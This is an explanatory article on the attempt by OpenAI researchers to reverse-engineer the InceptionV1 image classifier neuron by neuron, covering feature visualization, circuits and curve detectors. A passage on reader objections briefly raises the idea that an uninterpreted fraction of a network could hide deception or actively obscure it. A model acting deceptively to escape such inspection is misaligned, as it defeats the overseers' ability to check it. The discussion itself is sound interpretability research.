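# The attempt to reverse-engineer image classifiers neuron by neuron, and why it stayed incomplete

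## InceptionV1 and what it means to reverse-engineer a network

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "streetcar" or "fireboat". The best ones since 2012 have been neural networks, and nobody writes the rules they follow. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. The finished network works well, but training doesn't explain how it works. Between 2018 and 2021, a small team, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, tried to write that explanation for one classifier, InceptionV1. They went through it unit by unit, working out what each unit detects and how the weights make it detect that. They explained some parts in great detail but never explained the whole network.

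Researchers at Google built InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, for the 2014 ImageNet challenge, where it won the classification task, which was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. About a hundred of those categories are kinds of dog, which is why so many of the network's internal detectors relate to dogs. InceptionV1 was small even for its time, with around five million parameters, a twelfth of the roughly 60 million in the network that won in 2012. The OpenAI team put the number of neurons at around 10,000, few enough for a group of people to go through.

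InceptionV1 appealed to the team for more than its size. Chris Olah, who started the project, had used the network earlier at Google. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which he wrote with colleagues there, says they chose it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. So the team picked a network that already looked readable, which makes success on it weaker evidence about networks in general than success on a randomly chosen one would have been.

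### How the network computes

The input is a grid of pixels with three numbers for each pixel: red, green and blue. The first layer, conv2d0, slides 64 small filters over this grid. A filter is a block of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels by 3 colours. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products, which gives a large number where the patch matches the filter's pattern. This operation is called a convolution, which is why the network is called a convolutional network. The result is a coarser grid with 64 numbers, called channels, at each position instead of three. The next layer does the same to that grid, and so on.

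In symbols, the activation of channel $j$ at position $(x,y)$ is

$$h_j(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j+\sum_i\sum_{u,v} w_{ij}(u,v)\,h_i(x+u,\,y+v)\Big)$$

where the $h_i$ are the channels of the layer before, $w_{ij}(u,v)$ is the weight from channel $i$ at offset $(u,v)$, and $b_j$ is a constant. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. Without some step of this kind extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

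The weights do not depend on $(x,y)$, so a channel applies one and the same detector everywhere in the image. This is why the OpenAI team counts a whole channel as one neuron. The layer mixed3a, for example, has 256 channels on a grid of 28 by 28 positions. That makes 200,704 activations for every image but only 256 detectors to understand. (Older writing by the same people can confuse a reader here: in *Building Blocks* a "neuron" is one channel at one position.)

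With a 5×5 filter, the connection from one neuron to another is a 5×5 grid of numbers, which can be viewed as a small picture. A positive number means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative number means that it inhibits it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector in the middle of InceptionV1 that responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top.

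InceptionV1 starts with three plain convolutional layers (conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2), followed by nine compound layers (mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b). Between some of the layers, a pooling step shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over all positions, and a final weighted sum turns the averages into 1,000 scores called logits, one per category. The team calls the first five layers, up to mixed3b, early vision. These layers contain 1,056 neurons.

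The compound layers are called "Inception blocks". Each runs four branches in parallel on the same input and stacks their outputs. The first branch uses 1×1 filters, which only mix the channels at a single position. The second and third use 3×3 and 5×5 filters, so that the block can detect patterns of different sizes. The fourth applies pooling and then a 1×1 convolution. In mixed3a, the four branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, respectively.

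In mixed3a, applying 5×5 filters directly to all 192 input channels to produce 32 outputs would take 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. The designers therefore put a 1×1 convolution in front that reduces the 192 channels to 16, so the branch needs only 3,072 + 12,800 = 15,872. This bottleneck makes the weights harder to read, because it puts 16 extra channels between the two neurons of interest. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and read the product as one 5×5 grid. They acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions, so the grid only approximates what the network computes.

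### Features, circuits and the two steps

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, so it assigns a number to each image. The interesting features are meaningful, which means they respond to a property that a person could state, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, but a network can also represent a property with a weighted combination of neurons. If $h$ is the list of all activations in a layer at one position, such a combination is a direction $v$ in the space of those lists, and its value is the dot product $v\cdot h$. A single neuron is the special case where $v$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

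A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The weight between two neurons in adjacent layers is an entry in the layer's weight matrix $W$, and the weight between two directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ is $n_1 W n_2^{T}$. The circuits the team studied were often small, with fewer than a dozen features. In 2020, the team presented the claim that networks consist of such features and circuits as a hypothesis.

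What would it take to do this for the whole network? Speaking at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020, Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, asked his audience to imagine a program with variables like `is_curve`, `is_wheel` and `is_car`, each set equal to a row of question marks. To recover the missing code one has to do two things:

1. Correctly understand all the neurons.
2. Understand the weights connecting them.

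In the deeper layers of a network, we need to know what the neurons detect before we can interpret the weights between them. A weight of 0.3 from neuron 17 to neuron 212 is meaningless on its own, but if the first neuron detects wheels and the second detects cars, the weight shows that a wheel counts as evidence for a car. People had long looked at the weights of the first layer, where the inputs are pixels and need no interpretation. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the machine instructions survive but the programmer's variable names do not.

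The method depends on naming all the neurons correctly in the first step. If a supposed wheel detector also fires for something else, every line of code that uses it will be wrong, even if one reads the numbers accurately. If a few neurons in one layer have no names, the logic of every neuron they feed will have gaps.

Most research on explaining neural networks had other aims. Much of it explained single predictions, such as why a network labelled a particular photograph "Labrador retriever". The usual tool was the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. *Building Blocks* criticizes saliency maps because one pixel means very little apart from its neighbours and because each map covers only one category at a time. It instead attributes the answer to channels inside the network, estimating each channel's effect by multiplying its activation by the rate at which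 the category's score rises with that activation. This improves on saliency maps by explaining a prediction in terms of, say, a floppy-ear detector instead of pixels, but each explanation still applies to only one photograph.

The weights are the same for every photograph, so an account of them should hold for all inputs. Such an account is also easy to refute if it is wrong. Olah and colleagues point out that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. They also concede that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about how the whole model behaves.

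### Finding out what a neuron detects

For the first step, the team relied mainly on two tools, the simpler of which is dataset examples. The researcher runs many real images through the network and looks at those that activate the neuron, both most strongly and moderately. This shows the full variety of things the neuron responds to in practice, but it can't easily separate features that appear together in photographs. Olah's example is neuron 409 of mixed4b, whose dataset examples suggest a dog-head detector. It could just as well be a detector for large snouts, or for a kind of fur that only grows on heads. More photographs of dogs will not settle the question, because the snout, eyes and fur nearly always appear together.

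Feature visualization gets around this by making the image from scratch. One starts with random noise $I$, computes how each pixel would have to change for the neuron to fire more, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats:

$$I \leftarrow I+\eta\,\nabla_I \sum_{x,y} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. This is ordinary gradient ascent, the same mathematics as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Features appear in the picture because they made the neuron fire more, so the picture provides causal evidence that a collection of photographs does not. For neuron 409, the result contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly like a head, which supports the dog-head reading. The team then used such pictures as the neurons' "variable names", reasoning that a picture is easier to remember than "4b:409".

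Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show in *Feature Visualization* that plain gradient ascent produces noise, dense high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't look like anything recognizable. They see a close relation between these patterns and adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to fool a classifier. They do not claim to understand fully where the patterns come from, but they attribute them partly to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time, both of which leave a checkerboard in the gradient.

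Researchers therefore have to push the image towards something natural. They can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, but this also removes legitimate edges. They can randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image a little before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes can grow. Or they can train a second network on real photographs and search only among the images it can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hardest to tell whether their content came from the classifier or the second network.

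Over 2,560 steps, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly used the random transformations: shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees, then another shift of up to 8 pixels. They also described the image as a sum of waves instead of pixels, rescaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, and removed the correlations between colours. This produced better pictures sooner. They could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different images.

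A single optimized image can still mislead. For neuron 143 of mixed4a, it shows eyes and downward curves, which might suggest "top of a dog's head". Optimizing several images at once, with a reward for differing from each other, produced some with no eyes at all, making "fur texture" the better guess. The dataset examples broadly supported this guess, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Each method therefore compensates for a weakness of the other, but both still rely on a person to look at pictures and choose a name, a step that later experiments tested.

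The appendix to *Feature Visualization* has such pictures for the channels of every layer from mixed3a to mixed5b, and gives a rough map of the network. Mixed3a and mixed3b hold local textures. Parts of objects begin to appear in mixed4a, and mixed4c has wheels, palm trees, houses and dogs on leashes. Mixed4d has detectors for particular kinds of snout, but also the first neurons that the appendix describes as reacting to several unrelated things. One in mixed4e responds to turtle shells and to fretted instruments. By mixed5b the pictures are "mostly nonsensical collages", and the neurons no longer seem to match any particular idea. These are impressions from browsing, not measurements. Still, three years before Olah's talk, the pictures already showed that his first step would get harder towards the top of the network.

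### Where the instruments came from

Erhan and colleagues optimized inputs to excite a unit in 2009. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, at New York University, worked from real photographs instead, projecting a neuron's activation back to the pixels that had caused it. Google researchers applied optimization to whole layers in 2015 and produced the psychedelic pictures of DeepDream. Google's blog post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) described the work on individual neurons as a continuation of DeepDream. Network Dissection, a 2017 project by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, replaced visual judgment of neurons with a score for how well the places where a neuron fires overlap with regions that people had labelled. It found single neurons interpretable more often than random directions, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference in 2013. Olah, Mordvintsev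 and Schubert mostly agreed with the newer result, which is some reason to begin with neurons, but they added that they had almost no clue how to choose meaningful directions. *Building Blocks* then combined the optimized pictures with attribution. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) moved away from single neurons again. It took activations from one random position in each of one million images, arranged them on a map by similarity and visualized the average of every cell. It compared neurons to letters of the alphabet, and the combinations that occur in practice to words. All of this work described activations or their influence on an answer, and left the weights between the hidden layers uninterpreted.

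## 2018 to 2020: the plan to study every neuron

Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and built the first tools for doing so. Gabriel Goh, a colleague at OpenAI, extended this work and found the first pattern that recurred in different parts of the network, the use of negative weights to make a detector more specialized. Nick Cammarata then studied larger and deeper circuits, while Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter built much of the software. The group called itself the Clarity team. *Introducing Activation Atlases*, an announcement Olah wrote with colleagues, reported that the team's work on activation atlases had given it "increased optimism" that people could interpret vision models "in a strong sense".

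In 2019 Olah presented the ideas in a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization and AI, and informally at several research institutes, including a neuroscience centre. Neuroscientists had argued for decades about what single cells respond to, and some criticized the team's methods. Brian Wandell pressed the team on tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the image changes, and on studying related neurons as a family. The team credited him with making the work much stronger.

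### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 in *Distill*, an online journal for machine-learning research with interactive diagrams. Olah and colleagues built the essay around three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

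Olah and colleagues added that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. They called all three claims speculative and had only anecdotal evidence for the one about different models. As a precedent, they cited three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form freely as crystals do, was badly wrong. They thought it useful to state a strong version of a belief even at the risk of being wrong.

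The claim about features was the most contested. Some researchers took meaningful neurons almost for granted. Others thought networks mostly respond to texture, or that people had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. The disagreement was hard to define because few people distinguished clearly between a detector for dogs and a detector for a texture that usually comes with dogs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) explains why the answer mattered so much to the team. If every neuron were meaningful, and the connections formed meaningful circuits, they would have a path to reverse-engineering a network completely. The same passage concedes that not every neuron is meaningful.

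After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron, "or in some cases, other directions", is understandable. That qualification makes the claim hard to refute. If a neuron makes no sense, the feature may lie along another direction, and a layer with hundreds of neurons has infinitely many. Testing the claim requires a way to find the right directions, which the team did not have in 2020.

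Olah and colleagues compare this work to microscopy partly because of how other researchers saw the field. They describe some anxiety among people who study the insides of networks that their work looks too qualitative to count as science. They point out that microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of qualitative drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The comparison is a fair defence of publishing pictures, but it is not evidence that neural networks have anything like cells.

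Some researchers wanted to judge explanations of networks by a benchmark score, and others by whether the explanations help users. In the essay, Olah and colleagues instead proposed the standard of natural science, under which a statement about a network is true or false and an experiment can refute it. Because true statements about a whole network are very hard to find, they proposed making them about tiny subgraphs, called circuits. A claim about the behaviour of a small enough circuit can be checked mathematically. They hoped that statements about the behaviour of a whole model could eventually be broken down into statements about circuits. The ambition to explain a whole network depends on this step, but the essay gives no example of it.

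### Reading the weights

To read a connection, the researcher picks a neuron, finds the neurons in the layer before with the largest weights to it, and puts a feature visualization beside each grid of weights. Where a bottleneck lies in between, the grid shows the product of the two sets of weights. Let $a_{ik}$ be the weight from input neuron $i$ to bottleneck channel $k$, and $c_{kj}(u,v)$ the weight from that channel to output neuron $j$ at offset $(u,v)$. The "expanded" weight is

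$$\tilde w_{ij}(u,v)=\sum_k a_{ik}\,c_{kj}(u,v)$$

Leaving the ReLU out of this product makes no difference where every bottleneck channel is positive. Where a channel would be negative, the network passes on zero, but the expanded weight still counts that channel's contribution. Voss and colleagues accept this error to avoid having to interpret the bottleneck channels themselves. A bottleneck compresses so much information into a few channels that each often responds to several unrelated things and cannot be given a sensible name.

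The same method works across whole layers. The team computed expanded weights as gradients, after replacing each non-linear operation with the closest linear one. Neuron 208 of mixed3b, for instance, takes its strongest input from several neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding its weights one layer further back shows more simply that these inputs together detect an absence of colour at the centre.

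Sometimes, however, the expansion removes exactly the thing one wants to see. Neuron 345 of mixed3b detects boundaries between objects, and one of its cues is a change from fine texture to coarse texture in either direction. Suppose, to simplify, that $l$ and $r$ are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. One neuron in the layer before computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(l-r)$, another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-l)$, and the boundary detector adds them:

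$$\mathrm{ReLU}(l-r)+\mathrm{ReLU}(r-l)=|l-r|$$

Without the ReLUs, the sum is $(l-r)+(r-l)=0$. The expanded weights therefore show no effect of fine texture on the boundary detector, even though the effect is strong and changes sign with the context. Voss and colleagues mention possible remedies, such as computing the largest effect one neuron could have on another or the gradient for particular images, but leave these for a future article.

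The team generally looked at the largest weights and left out a long tail of small ones that nobody had time to inspect. Voss and colleagues write that they don't know how much the small weights matter. This was a serious gap in a project meant to explain a network completely, because a reading based on a neuron's ten strongest connections can be correct about all ten and still miss a good part of what the neuron does.

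### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

The most elaborate circuit in *Zoom In* spans four layers and recognizes a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues found that the network does this with two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, rather than by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The pathways run side by side for three layers, and at every step each inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. In the last step, some neurons take positive input from both pathways and so respond to a dog's head in either pose.

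Olah and colleagues called this "unioning over cases", where the network detects each case separately and then accepts any of them. They considered it a circuit motif, a term they borrowed from systems biology for a pattern that recurs in many circuits. They hoped motifs would eventually save work, since someone who understands a motif already understands part of every circuit that contains it.

This circuit also depends on position. Some neurons in the middle of the circuit detect a head together with a neck, and their weights are positive for a head only on the side where it should be. In the final step, the regions that excite the pose-invariant neurons extend from the centre in different directions for the two poses, so the snouts converge on the same point.

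Because the pathways inhibit each other, the circuit also behaves a little like an exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If $l$ and $r$ stand for the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, the simplified formula is again $|l-r|$, which is large when there is strong evidence for only one pose and zero when the evidence for both is equal. The real weights are less balanced, and some parts of a head influence the later detectors without going through either pathway. But the formula shows why we have to follow a circuit like this layer by layer, since multiplying out its weights from end to end could cancel much of what it does.

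At CVPR in 2020, Olah reported a test of this account. When the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that face right. This is much better evidence than a plausible diagram, because the team's description of the neuron predicts this particular failure. The result shows that the network depends on the neuron, but it doesn't test the mutual inhibition. Testing that would require changing only the negative weights between the pathways and checking the response to each pose. *Zoom In* promised an article that would analyse the circuit in depth and test the theory by editing weights, but the nine articles in the *Distill* series don't include it.

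### A survey of 1,056 neurons

Olah had also set out to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1. This led to a survey of early vision, which the team published in 2020. The survey sorts the neurons into families using their visualizations, their dataset examples, and the weights into and out of them. Early vision was the easiest place to start because it has only about a tenth of the network's neurons and its circuits are only a few layers deep.

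Most of the 64 neurons in conv2d0 are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that responds to an edge at one angle. Both kinds appear in the first layer of every vision model the team had looked at, but they are unusually messy in InceptionV1. The team guessed that training signals had reached the early layers poorly, since the network predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train. Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, one the negative of the other, because a single filter misses edges at some positions.

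The next layer, conv2d1, uses these pairs. Its "complex Gabor" neurons respond to an edge at a given angle, regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. They resemble the "complex cells" of the visual cortex. If one filter computes $g$ and its partner $-g$, adding their outputs after the ReLU gives $|g|$, so the sum is a very small union over cases. The layer has only 1×1 filters, so each connection is a single number.

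In conv2d2, the 3×3 filters begin to combine edges at different positions. About a quarter of the layer's neurons respond most strongly to a single longer line. Others detect tiny curves or corners, and one detects a very small circle. These neurons are still not very selective. A line detector, for example, fires moderately for a small curve that touches the line.

The detectors in mixed3a are more varied than those in the previous layer. Small curves and circles from that layer combine into detectors for small circles and eyes, and lines combine into triangle detectors. The triangle detectors respond to triangles, but later layers seem to use them mostly as general detectors for several edges at once. Mixed3a also has detectors for larger curves, and for fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other.

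It also contains one of the simplest logical circuits in the network, a detector for black and white. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors:

$$h\approx\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b-\sum_i w_i\,c_i\Big)$$

Here the $c_i$ are the activations of the colour detectors, the $w_i$ are the sizes of the negative weights, and $b$ is whatever keeps the neuron on by default. Any strong colour switches the neuron off, so it roughly computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). The neuron can help the network recognize greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others.

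In mixed3b, the last of the five layers, boundary detectors combine several cues, including changes in colour and texture, and their response mostly doesn't depend on the direction of the change. The team came to see them as the "goal" of some earlier neurons, because training creates a detector only if later layers can use it. For example, a detector for fine texture beside coarse texture looks odd by itself, but makes more sense as a way to find the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. Mixed3b also has spiral detectors, crude detectors for very small heads, and neurons for fur that parts like hair on a person's head.

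Many neurons in this layer are hard to describe briefly. Some seem to be steps toward detecting a particular animal body part but also respond to much else. The survey places every neuron in a family, but the team called these families ad hoc. It suspected that some were real, while others were merely convenient or were guesses it had little confidence in. A few neurons have articles of their own, but the team looked at many others for only a few minutes, so their placement is often little more than a first impression.

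How a neuron is described depends heavily on the method used. Network Dissection, the automated scoring method from 2017, weakly matched many mixed3b neurons with whole objects, while the team saw curves and boundaries in that layer. Detectors for whole objects seem unlikely so early in the network. Network Dissection labelled neuron 372 a cat detector, but the team thought it responded to whiskers pointing left. The team's reading is more plausible, but it too came from people looking at pictures.

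### Working in the open

The team did not expect to study 10,000 neurons alone. *Distill* published the work as a "thread", a growing series of short articles with room for critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and anyone could join its discussion channel. By the time of the CVPR talk, Olah counted more than 300 members in the channel. About 20 were active, and about ten, from several institutions, were working on circuits projects.

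In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with visualizations of every significant neuron in eight or nine vision models (the announcement gives both numbers). According to InfoQ (2020), it has optimized pictures, dataset examples, and plots of how neurons respond to families of artificial images. Producing such a collection can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, which had kept some outsiders from checking the work. Microscope gave each neuron its own link, so if someone claimed that neuron 447 of mixed4c detects cars by combining the wheel detector 4b:373 with the window detector 4b:237, a sceptic could look at all three within seconds.

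Early readers liked the programme. The newsletter Dynamically Typed, in *Distill: Zoom in on Circuits*, called the essay "fascinating" and described it as an attempt to turn the field into a natural science. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, reviewed the series in his Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He was struck by how much it helped to name neurons by their pictures, and by how the researchers kept adding evidence after he was already convinced. He also noted that the circuits they understood were still far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters.

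Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, recommended the essay by Olah and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, because its claims were concrete enough for others to build on. One commenter responded by comparing neural networks to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Anyone can predict what a single cell will do next, but in general nobody can predict how the grid will look after a million steps without running it. A neural network might likewise be understandable in its parts but not as a whole. Another reader replied that a trained network differs from a random grid because it has learned from a world full of regular structure, such as trees and cars. That is a good reason to expect meaningful features, but a weaker reason to expect that a person could understand how thousands of them work together.

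Another objection concerned residual networks, a later design in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. One commenter, who had not yet read the essay, thought the success of extremely deep residual networks suggested a continuous "massaging" of the data more than a set of human-friendly decisions. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so the objection bears on how far the findings extend to other networks. *Zoom In* partly answers it by reporting curve detectors in a residual network too. But finding one familiar kind of detector near the input reveals little about what dozens of small corrections do in later layers.

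The objection most relevant to safety was that researchers might find plausible explanations for 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% contained something important, such as deception. One reader replied that anything so large would be hard to hide unless the network were actively obscuring it, but another doubted this. Someone else proposed rewriting the understood 95% as a separate program, discarding the rest, and measuring how much worse the result performed.

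## 2020 to 2021: curve detectors and the weights behind them

The team tried something close to this on a much smaller scale. It picked ten neurons in mixed3b that detect curves, studied them with every method it had, and then wrote a small network to do the same job. *Curve Detectors* (2020) describes what the ten neurons respond to, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the weights produce those responses. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton considered the curve detectors likely the best characterised neurons in the network.

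Curves were a good test case in the dispute over whether networks contain meaningful features. Most researchers accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, but many doubted reports of detectors for ears or faces. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges. They are also easy to draw by computer, so the team could make as many test images as it liked.

Finding curves in natural photographs is still hard, and the team considered it arguably unsolved in classical computer vision. InceptionV1 was trained only to classify photographs, but it developed curve detectors in the process.

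Each of the ten neurons responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, in its own range of orientations. Many other neurons in InceptionV1 use curves to detect something else, such as circles, spirals and S-shapes. The team did not count these as curve detectors, or detectors for straight lines and sharp corners.

### Four claims and seven kinds of evidence

It is fairly easy to show that when one of these neurons fires strongly, the image contains a curve. The team suspected that people disagreed about neurons partly because they had different further claims in mind, so it stated four of them separately:

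- Causality: curves themselves make the neurons fire, as opposed to something that tends to come with curves.
- Generality: the neurons respond to a wide variety of curves, whatever their colour, brightness or texture and over a wide range of radii.
- Purity: the neurons have no meaningful second function, so they are not polysemantic (a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things).
- Family: together, the ten neurons cover all orientations.

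In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence, none of them specific to curves:

1. Images that the researchers optimize to excite the neurons reliably contain curves.
2. The photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain less perfect curves.
3. The neurons respond as expected to synthetic images of curves.
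4. When the researchers rotate a photograph that excites one neuron, that neuron gradually stops firing and the next one in the family starts.
5. The weights into the neurons spell out a method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that take strong input from the curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. A person who understands the method can set the weights of a new network by hand and get similar detectors.

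The evidence from the weights and from the hand-made network also bears on the claim that people can understand circuits, because it depends on the weights being readable. Olah and colleagues conceded that the seven arguments together don't rule out the neurons also responding to something other than curves, but argued that any such stimulus must be rare or excite the neurons weakly.

Feature visualization gave the clearest result. The team repeated it with a reward for images that differ from each other, and every image for the curve neurons still showed curves. The same step had earlier changed the team's reading of neuron 143 in mixed4a from a dog's head to fur. The result is good evidence that no other stimulus excites the curve neurons about as strongly as curves do. It shows little about weak responses, because the method searches only for images that excite a neuron most.

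### One neuron on photographs

To study activations below the maximum, the team used real photographs and focused on one neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in layer mixed3b). It examined the value before the ReLU, which shows how far an inactive neuron is from activating. For 3b:379, this value averages about −200. It is positive in only about 11% of cases, and higher positive values are exponentially rarer.

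The team then sampled image crops at each level of this value. The crops with the highest values have curves much like the one in the neuron's feature visualization. Crops with weakly positive values have imperfect curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Those near zero mostly have straight lines or no arcs, though some have curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. These curves produce lower values than images with no curve, even though the ReLU later turns both into zero.

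Collections of crops can still mislead. Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are clocks, and someone who saw only these might call it a clock detector. The team therefore computed how much each neuron in the layer before had contributed to the response. If $w_i(u,v)$ is the weight from neuron $i$ at offset $(u,v)$ and $h_i$ is that neuron's activation, then its contribution from that position is

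$$c_i(u,v)=w_i(u,v)\,h_i(x+u,\,y+v)$$

The contributions and a constant add up to the value before the ReLU. This sum is exact only if one ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck, as the team usually did when reading weights. The team made optimized images from the absolute values of the contributions, so that inhibiting features would also appear, and these images showed curves.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 crops by hand, without knowing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The sample included a fixed number from each interval of 100 units of activation. He sorted the crops into four groups: curves in roughly the neuron's orientation, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and Cammarata had seen a curve in almost all the crops that strongly activated 3b:379.

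Strong firing is very rare, which makes the result harder to interpret. When images are weighted by how often they occur, most of those labelled as curves are ones to which the neuron responded weakly or not at all. This is partly due to labelling error. About 89% of all crops leave the neuron silent. If Cammarata wrongly saw a curve in 1% of those, the mistakes would make up 0.89% of all crops, which could easily exceed all the cases of strong firing. The team didn't publish the usual measure of how many curves the neuron catches, because such errors would dominate it.

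It preferred to ask how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average output. If $p(a)$ is the frequency of activation $a$, the average is

$$E[h]=\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da$$

and the contribution of a given level is $a\,p(a)$. This gives no weight to silence and little weight to barely firing. Suppose the frequencies fall off exactly as $e^{-a/s}$, where $s$ is the average activation when the neuron fires. Activations above $3s$ then make up only 5% of the cases in which it fires, but 20% of its total output. The measure makes sense because later layers receive the activations themselves, so a strong response affects them more than a weak one. It may even understate the importance of strong responses, since the pooling steps pass on only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

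By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the output of 3b:379. The team called this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Labelling errors were plausible because, after looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. Pictures made from the contributions also showed subtle curves in many images where he had found none, and the team concluded that the neuron was better than he was at finding curves in such cases.

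That argument is partly circular. The contributions come from neurons in mixed3a, and the ones with large weights to a curve detector mostly detect smaller curves and lines. A picture built from these contributions will tend to look curved, whatever was in the photograph. The 55% therefore supports the claim that 3b:379 mainly detects curves, but the neuron could serve other functions much more than the word "purity" suggests. Having a second person label the same images would have helped show how much of the remaining 45% was error.

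### Drawings and tuning curves

The team also plotted tuning curves for the whole family at once. Wandell had pressed the team about this kind of plot. The team took photographs that excited one of the neurons, rotated them in small steps, and recorded the responses of all ten neurons at each angle. Each neuron's response is bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stops firing another begins. The neurons are less regularly spaced than ten detectors set exactly 36 degrees apart, but the overlap in their responses supports the claim that they detect rotated versions of the same feature.

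Photographs aren't labeled with the radius or orientation of their curves, so the team also drew its own curves, an approach borrowed from experiments on curve-detecting cells in animals. It varied the orientation and curvature of simple arcs and plotted each neuron's response as a heat map. Some of these drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. Each neuron responded most strongly to arcs whose orientation and curvature resembled those in its feature visualization.

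The heat maps show roughly triangular regions of activity, because each neuron tolerates more variation in orientation when the curve is tighter. The reason is geometrical. Along an arc of length $L$ and radius $r$, the direction of the line changes by

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{L}{r}$$

A straight line has only one direction, while a full circle contains every direction. Some part of a tight curve therefore suits almost any curve detector, but a nearly straight curve suits only a few.

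The curve neurons respond to curvature itself, as well as to the direction of edges. They respond a little to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, so the team tested whether direction alone could explain their behaviour. It drew angles, each made of two straight lines meeting at a corner. A neuron responded somewhat when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the angle as a whole came closest to that curve. The team then rounded the corner step by step, and the response grew with each step. Changing the colour of the drawings or filling in the shapes made little difference, which supports the claim of generality.

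To compare layers, Cammarata introduced the radial tuning curve, which wraps the plot around a circle. The distance from the centre in each direction shows how strongly a neuron responds to curves in that orientation, so one picture can show a whole family of neurons. Researchers still use it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, applies it to transformers, a later type of image network, by drawing curves at many angles and recording a feature's largest response at each angle.

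In InceptionV1, the plots show curve detection developing over several layers. Conv2d2 has two early kinds of curve detector. One responds to several nested curves with increasing radii, and the other, which the team called a combed edge, responds to a line with smaller lines sticking out from it. Both also fire weakly for curves turned by 180 degrees, a response the team called an echo. The curve detectors in mixed3a still have echoes but look much more like the final ten in mixed3b, which have none.

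Neurons are harder to name in mixed4a, the next layer. Neuron 406 seems to detect curves facing upwards, but it also responds at two other angles. Its dataset examples show the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the team read it as a detector for a tilted circle in three dimensions rather than a flawed curve detector. The team admitted that this is a judgment call, because the network passes from abstract shapes to objects somewhere around this layer, and the exact point is unclear.

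### How the weights build a curve detector

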